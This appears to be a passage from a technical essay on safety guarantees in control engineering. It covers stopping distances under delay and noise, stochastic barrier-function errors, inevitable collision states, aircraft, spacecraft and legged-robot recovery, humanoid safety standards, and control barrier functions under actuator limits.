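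Sampling has a similar effect to delay. A digital controller reads its sensors at intervals and holds each command until the next reading. Suppose the car approaches the wall at 20 m/s and a simple filter checks ten times a second whether it still has the 25 metres it needs to stop. The check passes at 26 metres, but by the next check the car is at 24 metres and hits the wall at 4 m/s even with full braking. The filter in the first section avoided this by checking where the car would be at the next reading. A constraint can also be violated between two readings that both satisfy it. At 20 m/s the car moves 2 metres between readings, so a filter that checks only the sampled positions could miss a lamp post between them.

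A measurement error means that the true state could be any of several states, and the controller has to be safe in all of them. If the measured distance may be wrong by e metres and the measured speed by q m/s, the car needs a measured distance of at least

e + (v + q)²/(2a).

With errors of up to 1 metre and 1 m/s, the formula gives 28.6 metres at a measured 20 m/s. The speed error accounts for 2.6 of the 3.6 extra metres, and its share grows with speed. The formula works because full braking is the right response in every state the car might be in. Sometimes no single command is safe in every possible state. For example, if a robot is about to pass a pillar and its sensors can't tell which side of the centre line it is on, it may need to steer left in one possible state and right in another. It could recover from either state if it knew which one it was in.

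The errors also compound each other:

| What the guarantee allows for | Distance needed at a measured 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0 m |
| Measurement errors of 1 m and 1 m/s | 28.6 m |
| A push of 2 m/s² | 33.3 m |
| A delay of 0.5 s | 35.0 m |
| All three together | 52.1 m |

The three allowances add up to 22 metres when calculated separately, but the car needs an allowance of 27 metres when all three effects are combined. The car may actually be travelling at 21 m/s, the push can raise its speed to 22 m/s before the brakes respond, and the brakes then have to work against the push.

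### Noise without a bound

So far every disturbance has had a largest possible value. But engineers often model noise with a bell curve, which makes very large values rare but never impossible. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* notes that potentially unbounded errors arise naturally when a robot builds a map while locating itself on it, or when it estimates its state with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements.

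With such unbounded noise in every step, the system will eventually leave any bounded set with probability one, whatever the controller does. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that sooner or later a single disturbance will be large enough to force it out in one step. Real gusts presumably have a largest value, so the impossibility of a permanent guarantee partly reflects the choice of model, but a proof can't use that value if nobody knows it.

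For a time, a theorem seemed to avoid this problem in continuous time. It uses a control barrier function h, which is nonnegative on the safe set and must satisfy a condition on its rate of change. Without noise, the system stays safe if h never decreases at a rate greater than its own value, because the fastest allowed decrease then slows to zero as h approaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) applied the same condition to the average rate of change of h in a noisy system and concluded that the system would stay safe for all time with probability one.

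Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, noticed that this contradicted another published result, and gave an example of a system that meets the condition but can leave the safe set. Clark and Fan (2023), in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, gave an even simpler example. A particle wanders at random along a line with no control (Brownian motion), and the safe set is x ≥ 0. With h = x, the average rate of change of h is zero. The condition requires this rate to be at least −x, so it holds everywhere in the safe set. But a particle that starts at x = 1 has a 32 per cent chance of crossing zero within one unit of time, and a 92 per cent chance within a hundred.

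So and colleagues also found the mistake in the proof. The proof divides time into intervals that begin and end when h crosses a certain level, and shows that the claim holds in each. This works only if the intervals together cover all of time. Once h reaches the level under random noise, it crosses infinitely often in an instant, so the proof covers only the time up to the first crossing. By the time they found the mistake, five other papers had relied on the guarantee. Andrew Clark, who wrote the original paper, co-authored the correction.

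A related guarantee still holds, using a function that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set, such as 1/h. A new proof by So and colleagues shows that this keeps the system safe with probability one. But the controller's push must then grow without limit as the system nears the edge, and even an unlimited push can fail if it grows too slowly. If the noise has constant strength σ, a push that grows like 1/√h may let the system reach the edge, while a push of at least σ²/(2h) never does. No real actuator can push without limit. Nishimura and Hoshino note that the alternative is for the noise to vanish at the edge, roughly as when a car is parked with its brakes on and the gusts are too weak to move it.

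For most machines, then, the realistic goal is a high probability of safety over a limited time. If each step is safe with probability at least 1 − δ whatever happened before, then H steps are all safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. For a 99 per cent chance of staying safe for an hour at ten steps a second, δ can be at most about 1 in 3.6 million.

The margin required depends on what the designer knows about the noise. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* gives a condition that needs only the mean and variance of the margin left after each step. At this value of δ, the mean would have to be about 1,900 standard deviations above zero. If the designer knew that the noise was normally distributed, 5 would be enough. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the distribution's far tail, where data is scarcest.

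Bounds on the probability of failure can also be far too pessimistic. Cosner and colleagues consider a controller that keeps the expected value of h at the next step at or above αh, for some α below one. If h can never exceed M and starts at h₀, the system stays safe for K steps with probability at least (h₀/M)α^K. With α = 0.99 and the best possible start, the guaranteed probability is only 37 per cent after a hundred steps, though the true figure may be much higher. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that such pessimism is avoidable in principle for systems described by polynomials. If the risk over the chosen period is strictly below the permitted level, some polynomial certificate can demonstrate it, though the polynomial may have to be of high degree.

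### Obstacles out of sight

A robot that can see only part of its surroundings has to be able to stop within the part it can see. Bekris, in *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States*, notes that braking manoeuvres are sufficient when the unknown obstacles stand still. If the robot can see s metres ahead, its speed must satisfy vr + v²/(2a) ≤ s, which gives a speed limit of

v = −ar + √(a²r² + 2as).

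With 40 metres of sight, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², the limit is 21.6 m/s, or 78 km/h. If fog cuts the view to 20 metres, the limit drops to 14.3 m/s. With 80 metres of sight, it rises only to 32 m/s.

When unseen obstacles can move, limiting the robot's speed is not enough to rule out collisions. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2011), in *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept*, assume only that the robot knows the highest speed at which anything around it can move. An object that can move in any direction at up to m metres per second could, after t seconds, be anywhere in a disc of radius mt metres. The robot has to allow for such a disc around every point at the edge of its view, since something could be about to emerge there. The discs grow until they cover everything the robot can see, which takes two seconds in a clear circle 40 metres in radius if objects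 can move at 20 m/s. After that, the robot is not certain to be safe anywhere, whether it moves or stands still.

Bouraine and colleagues, however, cite earlier proofs that a robot can always escape if it is sufficiently faster than the obstacles or if the obstacles first appear far enough away. They add that the proofs' assumptions rarely hold in the real world.

*Passive safety* is a weaker guarantee that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. A state is passively safe if at least one braking manoeuvre brings the robot to a stop before anything can hit it. If every braking manoeuvre might end in a collision first, the state is a *braking inevitable collision state*. The robot has to look ahead only for as long as it takes to stop, and it can ignore everything beyond the edge of its view, because an object from further away would have to cross that edge first. In a simulation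 of a car-like robot with nine braking manoeuvres, among three fixed and two moving obstacles, the set calculations took only a few milliseconds.

If everything that moves obeyed passive safety, there would be no collisions, since at least one party has to be moving. But under passive safety, a robot at rest counts as safe even if it is directly in the path of a cyclist who has no time to brake. Bouraine and colleagues mention a stricter version, *passive friendly* safety, which also requires that the other party has had time to stop or steer clear. The Waymo car in Santa Monica was still moving when it struck the child, so that collision did not meet even the weaker standard.

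Passive safety also implies a speed limit, and a lower one than for fixed obstacles. Bekris describes a planner by Alami and colleagues that treats the edge of the robot's view as a line of moving obstacles and chooses speeds at which the robot can stop before any of them arrives. For the car, an object approaching at m metres per second covers m(r + v/a) metres before the car is at rest, so the condition becomes

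vr + v²/(2a) + m(r + v/a) ≤ s.

If the car can see 40 metres ahead, it may drive at up to 19.7 m/s when the only things that could appear are pedestrians moving at 2 m/s. If another car could come towards it at 20 m/s, the limit is 8.5 m/s.

### When the worst case forbids movement

The same formula shows why many roboticists object to worst-case assumptions. If a pedestrian could step out of a hidden doorway 5 metres ahead and walk towards the car at 2 m/s, the car may drive no faster than 4 m/s. If the doorway is 1 metre ahead, the limit is zero, because the pedestrian could reach the car before its brakes respond, and people on a crowded pavement are constantly this close.

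In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues object that a robot in a busy pedestrian zone would have to stop and wait far too often if it avoided every state that might lead to a collision. They replace this yes-or-no test with a probability. For each braking manoeuvre, the robot predicts where people are likely to be and estimates the chance of hitting someone before it stops. The *probabilistic collision state* is the lowest of these estimates, and the designer decides how high it may be.

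Althoff and colleagues also account for people getting out of the way. In one simulated encounter with three people, the estimated risk was 40 per cent if they ignored the robot and 18 per cent if they tried to avoid it. In 800 random encounters grouped by starting distance, the largest average reduction in risk for any group was 48 per cent. These figures depend heavily on how hard people try to avoid the robot. Althoff and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that people use about half their full effort on average.

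Their estimate also understates the risk, because in each short interval it includes only the person most likely to be hit. If three people each posed an independent 10 per cent risk in the same interval, the estimate would be 10 per cent, although the chance of hitting at least one of them would be 27 per cent. Althoff and colleagues chose this lower bound so that a value of one would correspond exactly to an inevitable collision. A designer who wants to limit the actual risk needs an upper bound.

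Bouraine and colleagues object to probabilistic methods in general because such methods give no strict guarantee. The estimate here depends on a model of how people will react to an approaching robot. If people are less attentive than the model assumes, the robot will take greater risks than its designers meant to accept.

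## Machines for which stopping is not a safe state

The braking argument works because a stopped car can stay stopped. An aeroplane that loses its speed falls, a spacecraft near a space station keeps drifting, and a two-legged robot whose motors lose power in mid-stride topples over. A safety guarantee for one of these machines requires a different set of states, which the machine can reach before it hits anything and can then stay in.

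### A circle in free air

A fixed-wing aircraft comes closest to parking when it flies in a level circle. To turn, it banks by an angle φ, which tilts the lift L sideways. The vertical part of the lift carries the weight and the horizontal part bends the path:

L cos φ = mg and L sin φ = mv²/r.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the radius of the circle,

r = v²/(g tan φ).

At 50 m/s and 45° of bank, the turn radius r is about 255 metres, and one circuit takes 32 seconds. If the aircraft has a clear disc of air 510 metres across beside it, it can circle there until its fuel runs low. A bank of 60° would shrink the radius to 147 metres, but the wings would have to lift twice the aircraft's weight, which raises the stalling speed by 41 per cent.

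A car that can only brake needs the same 25 metres for a lamp post as for a wall. For the aircraft, the obstacle's width matters. Suppose it flies straight at the middle of a flat obstacle that is 2w wide and too tall to climb over, and that it can bank instantly. By the time a full turn has carried it w metres sideways, it has also moved forward by

√(r² − (r − w)²) = √(w(2r − w)).

The aircraft needs at least 71 metres, or 1.4 seconds of flight, to clear the edge of a tower 20 metres wide. If the obstacle is 510 metres wide or more, the aircraft cannot get round the end and has to turn away in front of it, which takes 255 metres, or 5.1 seconds.

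The unrecoverable states therefore have different shapes. For an aircraft flying straight at a long wall, they form a strip 255 metres deep along the wall's face. In front of the tower, they form a small patch, 71 metres deep in the middle and tapering to nothing at the edges. An aircraft that approaches the long wall at 30° from head-on needs only half the distance it would need head-on.

An aeroplane that enters the cave described in *The region of inevitable collision* can avoid crashing only if the corridors lead back out or open into a chamber wide enough to circle in.

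Wind enlarges the smallest circle an aircraft can hold over the ground. In a 10 m/s wind, an aircraft at a constant bank drifts 320 metres downwind on each circuit. To stay over the same ground, it must bank most steeply where the wind is directly behind it and its ground speed is 60 m/s. With the same 45° bank limit, the smallest circle it can hold has a radius of 367 metres.

### Approach paths that miss the target

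A spacecraft approaching a station can slow down only with its thrusters, so mission designers have to ask where it will go if they fail. An approach path is passively safe if the craft would then coast past without touching the target. (Bouraine and colleagues' passive safety is a different idea, in which a robot has to be at rest when something hits it.)

Let x be the craft's height above the target, y its distance ahead and z its distance to the side. If the target is on a circular orbit and turns through n radians per second, a nearby craft without thrust approximately follows the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations:

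x″ = 3n²x + 2ny′, y″ = −2nx′, z″ = −n²z.

Stopping beside the target is not safe under these equations. A craft that stops 100 metres behind the target, but one metre too low, gains 38 metres on it every orbit. If each orbit takes 90 minutes, the craft passes less than 7 metres below the target's centre after about four hours, and probably collides with it if the target is a space station.

A better place to wait is a path that winds round the target's line of flight:

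x = ρ cos nt, y = y₀ − 2ρ sin nt, z = ρ sin nt.

This satisfies all three equations without any thrust, and x² + z² always equals ρ², so with ρ = 100 metres the craft stays 100 metres from the line along which the target flies. Small errors in speed build up mainly along that line, so they stretch the path into a corkscrew that can pass the target without touching it. Designers can also use this drift to approach on purpose. If the craft's average height is one metre lower than the target's, it gains about 9 metres on the target per orbit.

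The guarantee covers a limited number of orbits, because the equations leave out air drag and other small forces. It also has to end before docking, since the last stretch of the path leads to contact. During that stretch, the craft depends on working thrusters or spares.

### Where the next foot must go

A walking robot spends much of its time in positions it could not hold if it froze. Engineers usually study its balance with the linear inverted pendulum, a model that puts the robot's whole mass at one point, at constant height H, on a leg that weighs nothing. Let x be the horizontal position of the mass and u the point where the ground pushes on the foot. The leg's force points from u towards the mass. Its vertical part has to equal the weight, so its horizontal part is mg(x − u)/H, and

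x″ = ω²(x − u), where ω = √(g/H).

The further the mass gets from the foot, the harder it accelerates away. Now let v be the speed of the mass and define

ξ = x + v/ω.

Differentiating gives ξ′ = ω(ξ − u). If the foot is at ξ, then ξ stays fixed, and the mass moves towards it and comes to rest above the foot. The point ξ is called the capture point. According to *Dynamic Walking* (2020), a review of two-legged robots, Pratt and Hof arrived at the idea independently.

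A robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and moving forward at 0.5 m/s has an ω of 3.3 per second and a capture point 0.15 metres ahead of its centre of mass. If its foot reaches only 0.12 metres ahead, the robot cannot stop without a step. Even if it does the best it can by pressing on its toes, the 3-centimetre gap between the toes and the capture point doubles every 0.21 seconds. After 0.3 seconds the capture point is 0.20 metres ahead of where the centre of mass started, and the robot can still recover by placing a foot there. Without a step, it could recover only from speeds up to 0.4 m/s.

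*Capturability-based analysis and control of legged locomotion, part 1* (Koolen, de Boer and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to several steps. A state is N-step capturable if the robot can stop within N steps. The N-step capture region contains the places where the robot can put its foot down and then stop within N − 1 further steps.

For the simplest robot, whose feet are single points, a short formula gives the size of the region. Suppose each step takes a time T and can be at most l long. Let d_N be the furthest the capture point may be ahead of the foot at the start of a step if the robot is to stop within N steps. During the step this distance grows by a factor of e^(ωT), and then the new foot lands up to l further forward. What remains must be no more than d_(N−1), so

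d_N = e^(−ωT)(l + d_(N−1)), with d_0 = 0.

With steps of 0.3 seconds and 0.4 metres, the limit is 0.15 metres for one step, 0.20 for two and 0.22 for three. Each extra step adds less than the one before, and the limit never exceeds 0.24 metres, which corresponds to a speed of 0.78 m/s if the mass is above the foot when the step begins. Beyond 0.24 metres, the robot falls however many steps it takes. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) notes that capturability grew out of viability theory. In those terms, the 0.24-metre limit is the forward edge of the model's viability kernel.

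The steps also need clear floor to land on. *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments* (Kyriakopoulos, Kumbhar and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot, that accounts for both capture regions and obstacles. The planner covers the free floor with overlapping rectangles and counts how many full-length steps fit between the robot's foot and the edge of its current rectangle. The capture point must then stay within the limit for that number of steps. The robot may switch to the next rectangle only when its centre of mass, its foot and the place where it could come to a stop are all inside it.

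In 100 random environments, each 50 metres square with a fifth of the area blocked, the robot reached its goal 92 to 94 per cent of the time. In the rest, the planner either found no corridor before the robot set out or left it stepping in place in front of a narrow gap. Stepping in place has the same role here as circling has for the aircraft. An earlier planner without capture regions sometimes found no admissible next step, which could leave a moving robot with nowhere to put its foot. In a simulated office, Digit also slowed and stepped in place at closed doors until they opened.

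Kyriakopoulos and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the pendulum model used for planning, and they tested the method in simulation. A real robot bends its knees, swings its arms and has heavy legs. Capture points are very hard to compute for general models of legged robots.

### The emergency stop

The conventional safe state for an industrial robot arm is with its joints braked and its power off. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of an IEEE study group, concludes that this does not carry over to humanoids, because a locked pose has to be treated as unstable and a loss of power at any time could make the robot fall. In the pendulum model, the example robot moving at 0.5 m/s can avoid falling only by taking its next step, which it cannot do without power.

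The average humanoid in the study group's survey is 1.63 metres tall and weighs 66 kg. If a rigid pole of that height topples from upright, its top hits the floor at nearly 7 m/s. Most safety standards require that "No new hazards shall be introduced during a stop", but stopping a humanoid may itself create a hazard by making it fall.

Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, added an external safety controller to an early version of the robot, which then fell whenever communication with the controller failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Later versions carry the safety computer on board and make a category 1 stop. This keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and only then shuts it off, according to The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025). Agility Robotics did not consider even this enough to protect people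 nearby, and kept the deployed robots behind barriers.

The company unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 for work without barriers. When its sensors detect a person, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Sitting is close to the car's state of rest, because a seated robot has little further to fall. But to sit down safely, the robot needs power, working joints and a clear patch of floor, so a controlled stop protects against a bad command or a lost radio link but not against a dead battery.

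Prather and Keller therefore rule out eliminating the hazard and discuss how to reduce the risk. In one example, the robot is surrounded by a zone with a radius equal to its height, stretched in the direction of travel. When someone enters the zone, the robot would stand still in a pose from which it would fall away from them if it lost power. This leaves open what happens when there are people on both sides.

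Proving that such measures work is also difficult. Engineers usually rate a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour, which suits a relay that wears out. But a robot can lose its balance with every component working, because the push was too hard or the floor too slippery. The study group therefore prefers success rates in stated conditions. It lists the capture point among the candidate metrics, but notes that most of these metrics describe only the present moment, while assessing a planned movement requires a prediction. When the group reported, nobody had published a standard test method specifically for humanoids. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, has since reported an international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles.

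### ISO 25785-1

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard for these machines. According to the proposal published by the British standards body BSI, existing standards left a gap because the one for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not apply in factories.

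ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* sets out the scope of the new standard, ISO 25785-1. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, not in homes or other non-industrial settings. It also excludes robots that a person steers continuously, rides or wears. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into particular applications.

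In mid-2026 the document was a committee draft, and consultation on it had begun. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. That would put publication in mid-2028. The draft still needs a wider round of comments and voting, then final approval.

China's first six national standards for humanoids will take effect sooner, on 1 April 2027, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], 2026). They require the robot to recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds, in which time the example robot's gap would grow by about 7 per cent. They also recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, which is the speed at which the example robot cannot stop without taking a step.

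## Barrier functions and the limits of the actuators

A filter that applied Nagumo's test directly would intervene only at the edge of the set, and then at full force. Control barrier functions let a filter act earlier and more gently. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) attribute the popularity of these functions to their simplicity, since they impose only one linear condition on the command in each state.

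### The barrier condition

As before, let h be nonnegative on the safe set and negative outside it. The barrier condition is

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where the gain γ is a positive number. Deep inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's test again.

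The function h is a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has an input that satisfies this condition. Any controller that always satisfies the condition, and whose commands vary continuously with the state, keeps the system in the set forever. Xiao and Belta state this invariance theorem in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*. With α(h) = γh, the condition implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h never falls below zero.

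For many machines, the input enters the equations of motion linearly, as in x′ = f(x) + g(x)u. The rate of change of h then splits into two parts,

ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u.

Here L_f h is the rate at which h would change with no input, and L_g h is the effect of each unit of input. Once the filter has measured the state, both are just numbers, and the barrier condition is a linear inequality in u. The filter takes the original controller's command u_nom and solves

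minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve many times a second. If u_nom satisfies the inequality, the filter sends it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the nearest command that satisfies it. Gessow, Ong and colleagues note in *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) that the filtered command varies continuously with the state as long as some input always satisfies the inequality strictly.

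The filter works well for a speed limit of 30 m/s. With h = 30 − v and γ = 1, the condition is u ≤ 30 − v. The car may accelerate at up to 10 m/s² when travelling at 20 m/s, at up to 2 m/s² at 28 m/s, and not at all at the limit.

### A chain of conditions for position limits

For the wall, the obvious choice is h = d. But ḣ is then −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ γd.

As in Nagumo's test, the input does not appear in the condition, so the quadratic program cannot use the input to satisfy it. Xiao and Belta encounter the same problem with a car that must keep its distance from the one in front.

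The repair is to treat v ≤ γd as a constraint in its own right. Rename the gain γ₁ and let ψ = γ₁d − v. The rate of change of ψ is −γ₁v − u, which does contain the input, so the filter can impose the barrier condition on ψ with a second gain γ₂:

u ≤ γ₁γ₂d − (γ₁ + γ₂)v.

If ψ starts nonnegative, this keeps it nonnegative. Since ψ ≥ 0 is the barrier condition for d, d stays nonnegative too. The chain therefore guarantees safety only from states that satisfy both d ≥ 0 and v ≤ γ₁d.

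A constraint of relative degree r needs a chain of r conditions. If every α in the chain is a gain times its argument, as here, h is an exponential barrier function. Xiao and Belta generalised this to high-order barrier functions, in which each α can be any differentiable increasing function that is zero at zero.

### What the chain certifies for the running car

With γ₁ = 1, the certified set is v ≤ d. It includes the doomed car, 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s.

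The algebra is correct but leaves out the limit on braking. On the edge of the set, where v = γ₁d, the chain requires a deceleration of γ₁v. For the car that cannot stop in time, this is 20 m/s², but the brakes can provide only 8. For the chain to be valid at all speeds up to 20 m/s, 20γ₁ must not exceed 8, so γ₁ can be at most 0.4. At 20 m/s, the car must then be at least 50 metres from the wall, twice the distance it needs to stop.

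| Speed | Distance the car needs | Certified from, γ₁ = 1 | Certified from, γ₁ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 4 m | 8 m | 20 m |
| 12 m/s | 9 m | 12 m | 30 m |
| 16 m/s | 16 m | 16 m | 40 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 20 m | 50 m |

With γ₁ = 1, the brakes can provide the deceleration the chain requires only up to 8 m/s. At 12 m/s and 12 metres from the wall, they cannot provide the required 12 m/s², but the car still stops 3 metres before the wall. Above 16 m/s, a car on the edge of the certified set hits the wall.

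The rule v ≤ γ₁d requires a time gap of at least 1/γ₁ seconds. Setting γ₁ = 0.5 gives the two-second gap that failed Nagumo's test above 16 m/s.

Ordinary testing might not reveal the fault. Suppose both gains are 1 and the car approaches from far away at a steady 20 m/s. The filter starts to brake 40 metres from the wall and smoothly increases the braking to a peak of 7.4 m/s² one second later. This is within the limit, so every such test succeeds. But if a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car is suddenly in a state that the formula certifies as safe, even though the brakes can't stop the car in time.

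A better function for this car is

h = √(2ad) − v,

which is nonnegative on exactly the recoverable states. For a = 8 m/s² it is 4√d − v, and its rate of change is −2v/√d − u. On the edge, where v = 4√d, this equals −8 − u, so full braking is just enough. Everywhere else in the set, less will do. The exact set therefore has a valid barrier function, and the brakes can always satisfy the condition.

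The choice of α now affects only how early the filter acts. If α(h) = kh and the car approaches at a steady 20 m/s, the filter starts braking at 43 metres for k = 1, at 34 metres for k = 2 and at 27 metres for k = 10. The linear chain with γ₁ = 0.4 and γ₂ = 1 would start braking at 70 metres.

The improved function is almost a high-order barrier function, with √(2ad) replacing γ₁d in the first step of the chain. Xiao and Belta's theorem excludes it only because the square root has infinite slope at d = 0. The equivalent function d − v²/(2a) has the same boundary and avoids this problem.

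### Guarantees that assume unlimited force

Many published guarantees have the same weakness as the chain with γ₁ = 1, because their definitions require only that some input, however large, satisfies the barrier condition. Choi and colleagues state that their analysis assumes unbounded inputs. Breeden and Panagou (2021) point out in *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* that several earlier constructions are provably feasible only under this assumption, although careful tuning may keep particular runs within the input limits.

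Xiao and Belta discuss the conflict with braking limits and recommend smaller gains. In their cruise-control simulation, a car with a desired speed of 24 m/s comes up behind one travelling at 13.9 m/s and may brake at no more than 0.4 g, or 3.9 m/s². With both gains equal to 1, the braking command stayed within this limit, even though the quadratic program did not include it. But the simulation started with the cars 100 metres apart. On the edge of the certified set, a car closing at 10 m/s would need to brake at about 10 m/s², so the simulation shows that the controller works from this starting point but does not establish that the whole set is safe.

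Breeden and Panagou build the actuators' limits into the barrier function. They choose an evasive manoeuvre that the actuators can perform, such as full braking, and define H(x) as the lowest value h would reach if the machine performed it from state x. (Their paper uses the opposite sign convention.) If H is nonnegative, the manoeuvre keeps the machine safe. They prove that H is a barrier function under the real input limits, because continuing the manoeuvre never lowers H. Backup barrier functions use a similar idea but also need a known safe set where the manoeuvre ends.

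For constraints of relative degree two, the function has a simple formula if, in every safe state, the controller can make ḧ equal to some fixed positive number a_max:

H = h when ḣ ≥ 0, and H = h − ḣ²/(2a_max) when ḣ < 0.

For the car, this gives d − v²/16 and the exact set. However, the formula requires a_max to be available everywhere. If one icy patch of the road limits the car to 3 m/s², the formula requires 67 metres at 20 m/s on the dry parts too. Using the manoeuvre itself instead of the formula avoids this, but the filter must then simulate the manoeuvre at every step.

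Breeden and Panagou compared both versions with an older barrier function in a simulation of a spacecraft flying round a sphere. With the older function, the quadratic program had no solution after 14 seconds, and they had to raise the thrust limits to finish the run. The new functions kept the spacecraft safe within the original limits. In another simulation, the spacecraft flew round the irregular asteroid Eros with one barrier function for each of 7,790 points on its surface.

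For machines with no convenient formula, designers compute barrier functions numerically or train neural networks to approximate them.

### Keeping a mass between two walls

Position limits on both sides cause a different problem. For the mass on the 50-metre track, a natural choice is h = 625 − x², which is positive between the walls and zero at them. But its slope is zero in the middle of the track, so the input has no effect on ḧ there.

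With both gains equal to 1, the chain breaks down at the centre if the mass is moving faster than 17.7 m/s, although speeds up to 20 m/s are recoverable there. At 20 m/s, the filter would require a forward acceleration of more than 800 m/s² when the mass is 10 centimetres short of the centre and braking of more than 900 m/s² when it is 10 centimetres past, even though the mass is furthest from both walls near the centre.

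*A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (Lanza, Köhler and colleagues, 2026) shows that any smooth function of position that is positive between the walls and not positive beyond them has zero slope somewhere between the walls, so no single such function can have relative degree two along the whole track. The designer can use a separate function for each wall, but then has to check that one input can satisfy both conditions.

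Rectified barrier functions keep a single function. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints*, start from the quantity s = ψ̇ + α(ψ), where ψ ≥ 0 is the original constraint. If s is nonnegative, the machine is not approaching the limit too fast, and nothing needs correcting. If s is negative, they subtract a penalty. In a simple version,

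h = ψ when s ≥ 0, and h = ψ − cs² when s < 0,

with a positive constant c. The name comes from the function max(0, r), which engineers call a rectified linear unit.

This works if ψ is not falling too fast in any state where the input has no effect. The mass meets this condition because ψ̇ is zero at the centre. Ong and colleagues compared the rectified function with one of Breeden and Panagou's type on a similar track. The certified sets were almost identical, but only the rectified function ensured that the filter would bring the mass back if it started outside the set.

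Rectification does not solve the actuator problem, since Ong and colleagues' definition also allows inputs of any size. For the car with ψ = d, α(d) = 0.1d and c = 1/16, the rectified function certifies speeds up to 4√d + 0.1d. At 20 metres this is 19.9 m/s, but the car can stop in that distance only from 17.9 m/s or less.

### When a machine has to turn first

Some machines have one input that affects their position quickly and another that affects it only through their orientation. A wheeled robot can drive forwards or turn, but it can't slide sideways. Turning only changes the direction in which it can drive. A quadrotor has to tilt before its thrust can push it sideways.

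A barrier function of position alone fails here. If the floor carries the robot sideways towards a boundary while it faces along the boundary, driving does not help, and turning has no immediate effect on the distance. The quadratic program sees no useful command. Bahati, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Dual Relative Degree*, build a function for such machines in two steps. They first pretend that the machine can move in any direction and find a barrier function h₀ and a safe controller for this simpler model. They then subtract a penalty for facing the wrong way:

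h = h₀ − V/μ.

V measures how far the machine's orientation is from the one the safe controller needs, and μ sets the size of the penalty, so a machine facing the wrong way has to stay further from the boundary. The function with this penalty is a valid barrier function if the machine can correct its orientation fast enough compared with the rate at which h₀ may shrink.

In one trial, a four-legged robot on a treadmill moving at 0.35 m/s stayed inside an ellipse, although it started facing an unsafe direction. In another, a quadrotor commanded to swing a metre to either side stayed behind a virtual fence at 0.2 metres. The theorem again assumes unlimited inputs, so it does not account for how fast a real robot can turn.

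### Disturbances and spare braking

Input-to-state safety extends barrier functions to disturbances that act through the same channel as the input, such as a push on the car. The filter adds a margin to the barrier condition:

ḣ ≥ −α(h) + ‖L_g h‖²/ε.

A smaller ε means a larger margin. If the disturbance never exceeds δ and α(h) = kh, h is guaranteed to stay above −εδ²/(4k). The system may therefore leave the original safe set, but only by a limited amount that grows with δ².

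The actuators have to supply the margin. For the car, L_g h is −1, so the margin is 1/ε of extra braking. With the exact function 4√d − v, the car already needs its full 8 m/s² of braking at the edge of the set, so it has none left for the margin.

Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, derive the exact limit. An admissible input can satisfy the condition if and only if

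ε ≥ ‖L_g h‖² / (L_f h + α(h) + σ),

where σ is the most that any admissible input can add to ḣ, provided the denominator is positive. At the edge of the car's exact set, the denominator is −8 + 0 + 8 = 0, so no ε works. If the designer instead assumes braking of only 6 m/s² and uses h = √(12d) − v, the denominator at the edge is 2. The smallest possible ε is then 0.5, which gives a margin of 2 m/s². The car needs 33 metres at 20 m/s, the same distance as in the game against a push of 2 m/s².

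With k = 1, ε = 0.5 and a stronger push of 4 m/s², the formula guarantees that the car reaches the wall at no more than 2 m/s, but only if the filter can brake without limit. With real brakes, a car that starts 33.3 metres from the wall at 20 m/s slows at only 4 m/s² and hits the wall at 11.5 m/s.

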